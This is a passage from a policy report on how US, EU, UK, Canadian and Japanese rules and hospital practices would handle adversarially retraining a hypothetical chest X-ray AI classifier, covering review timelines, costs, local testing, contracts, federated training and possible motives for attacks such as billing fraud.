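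It is less clear how often review would catch a harmful update. FDA reviewers mainly examine the manufacturer's evidence, so they are most useful when that evidence has a flaw, such as a test set that contains only obvious cases or that comes from the same hospitals as the training data. Review adds less if the manufacturer has already run a well-designed test on enough patients. The FDA accepts that, for many software changes, a manufacturer's quality system can reasonably assure safety without a new 510(k).

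A PCCP partly answers both arguments, because the FDA checks the test in advance and the manufacturer can then act quickly. It works best for routine retraining against attacks the manufacturer already knows about. In an emergency nobody anticipated, the manufacturer may have to warn hospitals, help them secure the path that images take to the software, or ask them to stop using the product until the FDA has cleared a new model.

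## How do European and British rules treat the same change?

Full adversarial retraining of the hypothetical chest X-ray classifier would almost certainly need outside review in the European Union too, by a notified body. Under limits that take effect in February 2027, the review can take up to 140 days, plus any pauses while the manufacturer answers questions. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will also require manufacturers to deal with adversarial examples where appropriate, but will let them choose how. British hospitals can currently use the version that an EU notified body has approved.

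### What counts as a significant change

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on devices, puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher. Such software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed collapsed lung can be serious, so class IIb is a reasonable assumption for the hypothetical product.

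For a class III device, the notified body examines the technical file and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then needs approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The FDA's 510(k) rule applies only to changes that could "significantly" affect safety or effectiveness, so the European threshold for these devices is lower.

For most class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and examines the files of a sample of products. The manufacturer must report plans for "substantial" changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers, but the MDR doesn't define "substantial". Each notified body must instead have its own procedures and contract terms for changes to a device's design, intended use or claims, including a way to judge how significant a change is. Two notified bodies could therefore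 treat the same small update differently. Few would call full adversarial retraining insignificant, especially if the manufacturer wants to claim that the new version resists attack.

The closest official examples come from guidance on older products. Devices certified under the directives that preceded the MDR can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if the manufacturer doesn't significantly change their design or intended purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, lists a changed algorithm as a significant change and a security update as an insignificant one. Adversarial retraining fits both descriptions, but because it changes diagnoses on ordinary X-rays, the manufacturer would be safer treating it as a changed algorithm. An older product would then need a full MDR certificate before the new version could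 be sold, which is much more work than having a single change reviewed.

A manufacturer that decides not to report a change may still have to defend that decision later. Certificates last at most five years. To renew a product certificate, the manufacturer must list every change to the device since the last certification, including any it did not report to the notified body.

### The time and cost of assessment

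Until 2026, the EU had no common time limits for these reviews. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down certain uniform quality management and procedural requirements* (2026) notes that assessments varied widely in length, often for no clear reason. The regulation gives a notified body 30 days to approve a planned change or decide that it needs further assessment. Further assessment can take another 90 days, and issuing a certificate supplement, if needed, another 20.

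The first 30 days begin only when the notified body has complete documentation. It can pause the review up to five times over the first two stages to ask for corrections or more information. The notified body has to agree these pauses with the manufacturer, and the regulation sets no maximum length for them. Five pauses of 30 days each would extend the total from 140 days to 290. If the change is big enough to need a completely new conformity assessment, the limits add up to 170 days before any pauses.

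These limits cover only review agreements signed after 25 February 2027 (Crawford and Loh, 2026, *Europe Legislates More Formal Notified Body Processes and Timelines Part 2*), so they don't help a manufacturer that has already signed one. A notified body that misses a deadline can't refuse the change because of the delay, so the manufacturer still gets a decision, but later.

The cost is harder to establish, because notified bodies set their own fees and the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's single published charge for a 510(k). The new regulation requires notified bodies to include the estimated total and possible extra costs in their quotations, and to warn the manufacturer before exceeding the estimate by more than 10%. From 2028, each notified body must also publish the median cost and duration of its assessments every year, including assessments of changes to devices.

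If a notified body charged €300 an hour, a 40-hour review of the retrained classifier would cost €12,000 and a 100-hour review €30,000. A vendor that sells in both Europe and the United States has to pay for a review in each. It may be able to use the same $35,000 set of labelled X-rays for both, if the patients and scanners in the set resemble those in European and American hospitals.

### Does Article 15 require adversarial training?

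The AI Act classes an AI product as high-risk if EU device law requires a notified body to assess it, so the hypothetical classifier is high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and other attacks on AI.

Article 15 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" adversarial attacks, "where appropriate", but doesn't name adversarial training. The measures should suit the circumstances and the risks. A manufacturer could combine digital signatures on images with restricted access to the image archive and a procedure for withdrawing the AI during an attack. The Act's preamble supports this reading, because it directs providers to consider the computer infrastructure around the model as well as the model itself.

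One argument against relying only on network security is that the Act lists adversarial examples separately because ordinary security may not stop them. A signature added when an X-ray leaves the scanner can't reveal an alteration made earlier inside the scanner. A manufacturer that relies only on network security should therefore explain who could alter an image before it is signed, and why that risk is acceptable. If it can't, it needs a defence in or around the model. Adversarial training has better evidence behind it than most filters.

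Article 15 also gives a manufacturer a reason to avoid heavy adversarial training, because it requires appropriate accuracy and the manufacturer has to declare the product's accuracy in the instructions for use. The eye-disease model that Dong and colleagues trained lost 12.5 points of clean accuracy. A manufacturer would struggle to justify such a loss under the article, even if the model resisted attacks much better. The manufacturer has to choose a defence that keeps both accuracy and security acceptable, and may have to revise the instructions after retraining.

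**Harmonised standards.** Technical standards could make these duties more precise. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the Commission has listed for the AI Act, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on robustness and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

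Even a standard that recommended adversarial training wouldn't make it compulsory, because a manufacturer may show compliance in another way. But a manufacturer that followed the standard could rely on the presumption of conformity, while one that chose digital signatures instead would have to persuade its notified body that they were good enough.

### When a required defence triggers a review

A manufacturer can avoid an extra review by adversarially training the model before a new product's first assessment. If the product is already on sale, making it more resistant to attack may require another assessment.

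The manufacturer has to assess a change separately under the MDR and the AI Act. In June 2025, the MDCG (2025) and the EU's AI Board published MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the device rules and the AI Act fit together. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary on the guidance, explains that a "substantial modification" under the AI Act isn't necessarily a significant change under the MDR, or the reverse. One notified body can cover both laws in a single assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't have to put the device through a separate AI Act procedure.

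Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. Adversarial retraining keeps the same purpose, but it could affect compliance. It might reduce clean accuracy below what Article 15 allows. Better robustness also affects compliance, at least on a literal reading, although it would be odd to require a new assessment only because a product had become safer. To avoid a new assessment, a manufacturer would need evidence that the retrained model had not become worse in some other respect.

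Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after sale if the manufacturer determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The hypothetical product doesn't learn after sale, but it can probably still avoid a new assessment for changes planned for in the first one, since the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes them.

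The manufacturer could therefore describe annual adversarial retraining in its technical file, including the perturbation budget, the tests and how much sensitivity the model may lose. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but it satisfies only the AI Act's rule on planned changes. The MDR has no general exemption for changes agreed in advance, so the notified body might still have to approve each retrained version as a change to the device, which can take months.

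### Law in force and law still in negotiation

The AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027, the date given in MDCG 2025-6. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU has since postponed them through the AI Omnibus, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. A table of deadlines from FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The requirements apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

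The Omnibus keeps medical devices fully within the Act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Council and Parliament agreed to this in May 2026. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving devices to a part of the Act under which most of its requirements would no longer apply directly.

The proposal to move medical devices is part of a wider revision of the MDR that the EU hasn't yet adopted. Under the revision, a manufacturer could agree a change control plan with a notified body and then make the agreed changes without asking for approval each time, as Bristows' *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul* explains. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to make it easier to change software, including AI.

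Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) describes three groups of changes outside a plan. Manufacturers could make the first without telling the notified body, would have to report the second but could make them without waiting, and would need approval before making the third. A login patch might belong in the first group. Full adversarial retraining would probably need prior approval unless a plan covered it, because it could lower sensitivity. Baker McKenzie warns that manufacturers might not benefit immediately, because notified bodies would also have to revise their procedures and perhaps their contracts.

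Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says the committee wants some updates to stop triggering a full repeat of the conformity assessment. It also wants to remove requirements that the AI Act and the MDR duplicate, and asks the Commission to write AI rules specifically for devices. A vote of the whole Parliament was due between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow. The legal position at the start of December 2026 was therefore as follows:

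| Rule | Status | Effect on adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MDR rules on changed devices | In force | A notified body will probably have to approve the new version |
| Time limits for notified bodies | Adopted, for agreements signed after 25 February 2027 | Up to 140 days plus pauses |
| AI Act requirements for AI in devices | Adopted, from 2 August 2028 | Measures against adversarial examples where appropriate |
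| Agreed change control plans under the MDR | Proposed | Later versions could avoid separate approval |
| AI rules written specifically for devices | Proposed | Could replace or adapt requirements such as Article 15 |

Despite the postponement, manufacturers can't ignore attacks until 2028. The MDR already requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The MDR doesn't mention adversarial examples, so a notified body has less explicit grounds for asking about them than it will under Article 15, but it could still ask why a known weakness is missing from the manufacturer's risk analysis.

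### The hypothetical product in the EU

Suppose the manufacturer signs an agreement in March 2027 and sends complete documentation to its notified body on 1 April. The notified body takes 30 days to decide that the retrained model needs further assessment, then uses the full 90 days. It also stops the clock twice, for 30 days each, and takes 20 days to issue a supplement to the certificate. The manufacturer gets final approval on 18 October, 200 days after submitting the change, and can then sell the new version throughout the EU.

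That review involves only the MDR, because the AI Act's requirements for devices won't yet apply. High-risk systems already on the market when those requirements begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If the manufacturer retrains the model again in autumn 2028, it could lose this exemption and have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

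The manufacturer of an older product could therefore avoid Article 15 by leaving a vulnerable model unchanged, while a competitor that retrains its model to resist attack becomes subject to the full Act. The exemption spares manufacturers from rebuilding every existing product at once, but it also gives them a reason to delay this kind of improvement. To add adversarial training without also preparing for the AI Act, a manufacturer would have to submit the retrained model by mid-January 2028, allowing 200 days for review.

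A manufacturer that expects to retrain every year should probably prepare for the AI Act. If it describes the planned retraining in its first assessment under the Act, the retrained versions won't count as substantial modifications. If the MDR revision passes with its change control plans, one plan could serve under both laws. Until then, five annual versions could require five notified-body reviews, which would cost €60,000 at the assumed price of €12,000 each.

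An attack that is already harming patients might justify faster action. The MDR lets a national authority temporarily allow a device without the usual assessment if doing so serves public health or patient safety. The manufacturer has to justify the request, and the authorisation normally covers only that country. A vendor with customers in ten member states could have to persuade ten authorities, so it would probably ask hospitals to switch the product off first.

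### The routes into British hospitals

Northern Ireland follows the MDR, while Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU's earlier directives. Great Britain also accepts devices with a valid MDR certificate, at least until June 2030. Once the EU notified body approves the retrained classifier, the manufacturer can therefore supply the same version to British hospitals without a second full assessment. In the example above, both markets could receive it in October 2027.

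A manufacturer that sells only in Great Britain can use the domestic UKCA mark instead. An approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, assesses the product. The manufacturer must tell that body about substantial changes to the quality system or the range of products, and adversarial retraining of a diagnostic model would normally be worth reporting. However, some diagnostic software is still in the lowest class under these older rules, and its manufacturer certifies it without an approved body. No outside organisation would have to approve a retrained version of that software before sale, although the manufacturer would remain legally responsible for its safety.

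Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports agreeing changes in advance. In 2023, it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect their risks, rest on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the product's whole life. The principles alone don't release a manufacturer from its existing duties to an approved body, but the MHRA has said it intends to provide for such plans in British law. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes the UK as still updating its device legislation in May 2026 to align with international standards and ease access to the British market.

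The MHRA is also testing how its rules work for AI through the AI Airlock, a programme that began in 2024. Manufacturers bring real products and work through regulatory problems with the MHRA, the National Health Service and approved bodies. The five products in the pilot raised questions such as how to explain an AI's output, test systems that can invent information and notice when performance declines after installation. One participant, Newton's Tree, worked on a service that monitors AI products in hospitals.

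Such a service could detect a drop in sensitivity after retraining sooner than one hospital could, because it would combine results from many hospitals. A manufacturer could propose a plan for adversarial retraining as a test case, but the pilot doesn't show whether the MHRA would accept such a plan. Taking part isn't approval, so the manufacturer would still need to complete the normal route before selling the retrained version.

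Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 15 that names adversarial examples. A manufacturer that also sells in the EU will probably install the same robust model everywhere, because a separate British version would mean testing two models. A manufacturer that sells only in Great Britain has a weaker legal reason to pay for adversarial training, but it still has a general duty to control foreseeable risks.

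### Different update routes in Canada and Japan

In Canada, whether the manufacturer has to apply for a licence amendment can depend on the device's risk class. A class III or IV device needs an amendment for any significant change, including any that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. For a class II device, the manufacturer generally has to apply if it changes the device's purpose or the medical conditions it is used for, but not if it changes only performance. The retrained classifier could therefore need an application in class III but not in class II. The manufacturer would have a hard time keeping it in class II if a missed collapsed lung could put a patient in immediate danger.

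Japan's route could suit a product already on sale better than the American route. Since 2020, a manufacturer with an approved device has been able to ask the authorities to confirm a plan for future changes, without first applying for approval of a changed device. The manufacturer then retrains and tests the model as agreed. If the results meet the plan's criteria, it notifies the authorities 30 days before making the change and needs no further approval. The hypothetical product's first adversarially trained version could be part of such a plan if the Japanese authorities accepted the proposed tests. In the United States, that version would need its own 510(k).

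## What can hospitals afford to do themselves?

Most hospitals can check a retrained model for obvious failures before they use it. Few see enough patients to detect a small loss of sensitivity, and fewer still could retrain a model themselves. Hospitals mainly lack specialist staff, time and test data, while computing power is a smaller problem for an X-ray classifier.

### Testing the new version on local patients

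When a vendor ships a changed model, the hospital should run a local acceptance test, in which it tries the new version on its own scans before using it in patient care. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises this even for products with a CE mark, which shows that they meet EU rules.

*Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The software outlines healthy organs on CT scans so that staff can plan radiotherapy around them. A 2025 upgrade changed eight of its organ models. The team reran the software on stored scans from 75 patients, 18 to 21 for each of four body sites, and compared the results with outlines that doctors had already approved for treatment.

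Results for most organs changed little, and a few improved. But in one patient the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. The team also rejected the breast model, as it had in the previous version, after the model marked one patient's shoulder as breast. The average score for the spinal cord fell too, partly because the hospital's "spinal cord" outline traces the spinal canal, so the comparison involved two different structures. A vendor testing on its own data wouldn't have known about the hospital's labeling practice.

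A test on 18 patients can reveal a common failure but can easily miss a rare one. A failure that affects 5% of patients has a 60% chance of appearing at least once among 18, and one that affects 1% has a 17% chance. A test this small is almost useless for detecting a modest loss of sensitivity. Among 20 patients with disease, the hypothetical chest X-ray classifier would find 18 on average at 90% sensitivity and 17.6 at 88%.

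Larger local tests help less than their size suggests, because few of the patients tested may have the disease. A radiologist quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, said staff reviewed between a hundred and a thousand cases before adopting an AI tool. If 5% of patients have the disease, only 50 of a thousand consecutive X-rays come from patients who have it, and the measured sensitivity could easily be eight points too high or too low.

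The hospital can learn more by using the shortcut already suggested for manufacturers, which is to run both versions on the same X-rays and have a radiologist read only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 6% of a thousand X-rays, the radiologist would read 60, at a cost of $300. *EASE*, a paper on software that measures brain tumours, describes a similar routine in which staff rerun 20 reference scans for every update. They can install the update if the results stay the same. Otherwise, a specialist checks the new results, and the update goes ahead only if their quality is at least as good as before.

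The hospital also has to check the decision threshold. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on tuberculosis screening, describes an update to a chest X-ray product that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, which would raise false alarms from 542 to 769 per 1,000 people without tuberculosis. Resetting the threshold restored 90% sensitivity, but the new version was then not significantly better than the old one.

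Setting a threshold for one site can take thousands of scans. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the vendor used 10,000 cases from each of two English screening centres and said it would do the same before starting at any other centre. A hospital that reads 300 chest X-rays a day would take about a month to collect 10,000, and one that reads 30 a day would take 11 months. If adversarial training shifts the model's scores, the vendor may have to repeat this work at every site.

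### Connecting it, watching it and switching back

Even a good model can't help if it doesn't receive the scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* studied an AI product at NHS Grampian in Scotland in 2023. An old coding error ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, never went to the AI. Staff can catch this kind of fault by comparing the number of scans taken each day with the number analysed.

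The best evidence on installation comes from an English programme that gave £21 million to 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, for AI that reads chest scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with staff and suppliers and observations of meetings. The trusts used different image archives and radiology systems, so engineers often had to repeat the integration at each one. Many trusts also refused safety paperwork that wasn't in their own format, and some approval committees met infrequently.

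Before using the tool in patient care, sites tested it on old scans and then ran it in "shadow mode", where it read new patients' scans without influencing their care. Suppliers trained a few "super users", who trained their colleagues. One site kept a log of who had been trained, but recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more staff come and go.

The programme expected the first sites to start in December 2023. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the AI, and by June 2025, 43 were. An update should go faster because the contract and the connection already exist, but it can still require a new test, safety approval and notice to staff.

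The funding averages about £318,000 per trust, which roughly indicates the scale of a first installation but not its actual cost. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, describes implementation costs as modest for a radiology department and reports notable gaps in the records. Trusts often gave IT specialists, data managers or clinicians project work on top of their normal duties, which sometimes delayed the launch. The evaluators give no total for staff hours, so any estimate for a retrained model would be a guess.

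Hospitals monitor AI less well than they test it. At a European radiology congress in 2026, the researcher Kicky van Leeuwen said that most institutions invest heavily in acceptance tests and relatively little in what follows (DI Europe, *Ethical AI*). The English trusts also had trouble with monitoring. They had to provide baseline data to receive their funding, but Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) had submissions from only eight of 11 networks to examine in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*.

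A hospital also needs a way to restore the old version. After a security update, however, restoring the old model also brings back the weakness the vendor was trying to fix. If neither version is safe, the hospital may have to switch the AI off.

### Which hospitals already test their AI?

The main US evidence comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a *Health Affairs* study of 2,425 hospitals' 2023 answers. About 65% used predictive models; 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to have models and to evaluate them.

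According to ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 71% checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% in 2023, and 57% checked them for bias, up from 44%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after launch.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals could test a retrained X-ray classifier. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, the answers are self-reported, and any check of accuracy may count, however small. The questions also concerned models built into electronic health records, such as those that predict which patients will deteriorate. In the 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 55% used AI to help interpret medical images, and 73% of those got it only from sources other than their records vendor (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread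 than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

Use of predictive AI varies widely, as ONC's 2024 figures show:

| Hospital type | Share using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 96% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| Urban | 81% |
| Rural | 56% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Non-profit | 80% |
| Government-owned | 44% |

These groups overlap, since small hospitals are often rural too. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* separates the effects statistically. Belonging to a hospital system raised the likelihood of adoption by 26.8 percentage points and being large raised it by 15.2, while being in a metropolitan area added only 4.3. A rural hospital in a large system may therefore be more likely to adopt machine learning than an independent one in a city, perhaps because it can use the system's specialists and contracts.

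The gap in imaging AI use between larger and smaller hospitals is clearest in a 2022 survey of 491 hospital leaders, radiologists and other staff, reported in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Use was 54% in hospitals with more than 100 beds and 35% in smaller ones. It was also higher in teaching hospitals (54%) than in others (42%).

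### Is computing power really the obstacle?

Hospitals seem to have enough computing power to run an acceptance test, though people often claim they don't. At the processing speeds that Barati and colleagues report, the upgraded software could outline all 95 patients in their study, including 20 new abdominal cases, in about 100 minutes. A retrained classifier with the same architecture also runs on the same hardware as the old one.

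Retraining needs more hardware, which a hospital can rent, although rules on patient data may limit where it can send its X-rays. The 25-run programme for the hypothetical product cost $6,750. Hardware becomes an obstacle for 3D scans and for filters that run the model thousands of times per patient.

Published counts of graphics processors in hospitals are hard to find, so the claim is difficult to test directly. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders. While 92% said they tested AI they had bought before using it, only 44%, or about 11 people, had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. The main barriers to adopting AI were limited resources, too little time and a shortage of specialists. The sample is tiny, and UPMC, a large health system in Pennsylvania, uses the same page to promote its own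 testing platform.

Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety. The share was 6.8% in large health systems and 2.3% in small hospitals. At that 2.3% share, a small hospital with a $1 million IT quality or safety budget would have $23,000 for AI governance and safety, less than the $35,000 that labels for one non-inferiority test would cost. The survey figures don't show how much of this money would go to security.

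### What a buyer can demand

A hospital that buys its AI has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can't retrain the model, but it can require evidence and reasonable notice. The following terms would suit the hypothetical product:

| Contract term | What it gives the hospital |
|---|---|
| Notice of every change to the weights, threshold or filter, with a version number | Time to test, and a record of which version read each scan |
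| Access to both versions for a trial period | A direct comparison on local X-rays |
| Accuracy on clean and attacked images, with the attack and perturbation budget named | A robustness claim that an expert can check |
| The share of ordinary diagnoses that changed | An estimate of how much local testing the update needs |
| The option to return to the old version for a fixed time | A way back if the new one performs badly |
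| A price for local integration and threshold setting | No unexpected bill with each update |
| Several months' notice before withdrawal | Time to change staffing and working routines |

The last term addresses a problem that hospitals have already had. DI Europe describes a chest X-ray tool in southwest London that helped to shorten a cancer pathway from six days to three and a half. The hospital lost funding in 2025, and staff had one week's notice that the tool, which they had used for two years, would go. Nuffield Trust reports that another English trust had to stop using its supplier's AI when the supplier went bankrupt. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* also recommends a right to audit the vendor, though a hospital without specialists would have to pay someone else to do the audit.

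Better documents help only if buyers can judge them. Ramsay and colleagues found that some members of the NHS buying panels lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI, and that suppliers sent so much technical material that readers could miss key details. Some networks therefore asked each member to assess only the material on their own subject. For adversarial robustness, a one-page table of results would be more useful than a long technical file, as long as it lists the attack used.

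A small hospital may have little power to insist on any of this. A regional network has more power because it offers vendors many sites in one contract. In the ten English networks studied, 16 suppliers competed for contracts and only two won. Even a strong buyer can't make a vendor install a model that regulators haven't yet cleared. A vendor also has good reason to resist supporting an old version indefinitely.

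Hospitals also have legal duties that a contract can't remove. Hugh Harvey, a regulatory consultant quoted by DI Europe, told the same congress that under the EU's AI Act a hospital shares responsibility for oversight, risk management and monitoring and can't rely entirely on the vendor.

### Hospitals that build their own

About 55% of US hospitals with predictive AI reported using self-developed models in the 2025 survey. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means adapted from commercial models. Hospitals in a system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to report self-developed models, after allowing for other differences.

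A hospital that builds the hypothetical product itself would pay about $42,000 for 25 adversarial training runs and the labels for one test. A vendor with 100 customers could split that cost among them, at about $420 each. Finding enough test patients may be harder for the hospital than finding the money. If it reads 30 chest X-rays a day and 5% of them show disease, it would need more than two years to see the 1,180 diseased patients in the non-inferiority test.

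**The EU exemption.** The Medical Device Regulation spares a health institution most of its requirements, including assessment by a notified body, for a device that the institution makes and uses itself. The main conditions are:

- The device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- The institution doesn't transfer it to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
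- It works under a suitable quality management system and documents the device's design, manufacture and performance.
- It justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration about the device, answers the authorities' questions, reviews clinical experience and corrects faults.

The hospital could therefore install a retrained model without waiting up to 140 days for a notified body, which is an advantage after a new attack. On a literal reading, the AI Act's high-risk rules also seem not to apply, because no notified body has to assess the device. But the hospital still has to show that the new version is safe, and member states can restrict the exemption.

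A hospital might argue that it meets the condition about equivalent products because no commercial classifier resists attacks well enough for its patients, but this argument would fail once a vendor sold one that did. The ban on transfers also stops a university hospital from giving its robust model to a smaller hospital that is a separate legal entity.

The United States has no direct equivalent. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but software that analyses medical images still counts as one. FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far this exemption covers a whole hospital. The FDA has rarely acted against software that a hospital uses only on its own patients, and many hospitals therefore operate in legal uncertainty.

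The American College of Radiology (ACR) and a partner society offer some guidance on AI that the FDA doesn't regulate in their practice parameter for imaging AI. The parameter isn't law, but its preamble cites an Arizona opinion that courts can use published guidelines to help decide what care a patient was owed. A hospital that retrained its own model without testing it locally could find the lack of testing hard to defend after a missed diagnosis.

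### Who could share the work?

Hospitals in a region could share the testing. Twelve hospitals that each read 300 chest X-rays a day would together see 1,180 diseased patients in about a week, although confirming the diagnoses would take longer. They would need only one set of experts between them. A shared centre could also run white-box attacks if vendors agreed to supply the model's weights in confidence, which few would do for each hospital separately.

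Hospitals can share some of the work. The English networks chose products jointly, but most trusts still had to do their own integration and approvals. One network had already standardised its IT and could do much of the work once for all its members. Another tried to move its trusts to a common image archive during the AI programme, which delayed the AI. A regional centre could take over the large accuracy test, leaving each hospital to run a small test for faults like the timeout in Grampian.

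In the United States, independent assurance laboratories that would test AI for many hospitals are still mostly a proposal, but shared tools from the American College of Radiology are already in use. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes two of them: AI-LAB, which lets hospitals evaluate models on their own data, and Assess-AI, which monitors products after deployment. This monitoring can reveal whether retraining has made a model less accurate on ordinary cases, but it can't show how the model would respond to an attack that hasn't happened.

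ACR also recognises sites that follow its advice on governance, testing and monitoring. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, says that sites attest to their own practice, so this recognition is weak evidence that they test well. Formal accreditation could be stronger evidence, and AuntMinnie's conference report, *SIIM*, says the ACR council is expected to approve it in spring 2027.

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. In federated adversarial training, each hospital also generates attacks on its own images.

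Suppose ten hospitals hold 20,000 X-rays each and train the hypothetical product with TRADES. Each hospital needs about nine GPU-hours per run. The 25-run programme takes 225 GPU-hours, or about nine days on one graphics card. If the hospitals exchange the 100 megabytes of weights after each of 30 passes through the data, each sends and receives a total of six gigabytes per run, which an ordinary internet connection can handle.

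Such rare exchanges may weaken the protection. Between rounds, each hospital trains on attacks against its own copy of the model, and those may not be the worst attacks on the averaged model. The problem grows if the hospitals have different scanners or patients. Averaging after every batch of 64 images would avoid most of this problem, but each hospital would then transfer about 19 terabytes per run, which takes 17 days at 100 megabits per second.

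During the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions used ordinary federated learning to train a model that predicted patients' oxygen needs. In experiments with the adversarial version, researchers have mostly divided public image collections among simulated participants, and the method doesn't appear to have produced a diagnostic product in clinical use. Hospitals that trained a model together would also have to agree on who is legally the manufacturer. In the EU, the in-house exemption bans transfers, so it's doubtful that they could share the finished model under it.

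**Retraining by the vendor** has the most practical experience behind it, at least for ordinary updates. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a developer that updated its model when test results were poor. Testers measured diagnostic accuracy again after changes to the model's architecture but not after corrections to the code. Adversarial training would also require a new accuracy test, even though it doesn't change the architecture.

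Each hospital still pays for its own check and installation, and it can't count on savings from the AI to cover them. Harvey told the congress that there is too little evidence of significant savings for health systems. In England, public money has covered some of the costs. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* reports that the government pledged another £20 million in June 2026 to extend X-ray AI across the NHS by 2029. An independent rural hospital in the United States would usually have to pay from its own budget.

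## Is the risk of attack large enough to justify the cost?

The risk of attack is probably not yet large enough to justify retraining a diagnostic product already on sale. There is no well-supported public report of anyone using adversarial examples against a medical AI system in clinical use, and if retraining lowers sensitivity by even half a percentage point, it could cause more missed diagnoses than it prevents. The case is stronger for new products, which need testing and review anyway, and for models that decide payments, because the people who supply the images could profit from altering them.

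### Who would gain from fooling a model?

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) look for motives for attacks in the way American insurers pay doctors. They describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. Doctors bill with codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and insurers use software to catch suspicious claims. Some doctors "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Others stay within the rules but choose codes that insurers are more likely to pay. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, because insurers would probably refuse a claim for the syndrome itself.

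The authors expect the same behaviour to spread to images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier labels it cancerous. A fraudster might first send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer started checking whose mole it was, the fraudster could add an imperceptible perturbation to the real photograph, or photograph the mole from an angle that the classifier misclassifies. A well-meaning doctor might also manipulate a patient's record to get past software that wrongly blocks a painkiller, and a drug company might alter the scans in a trial.

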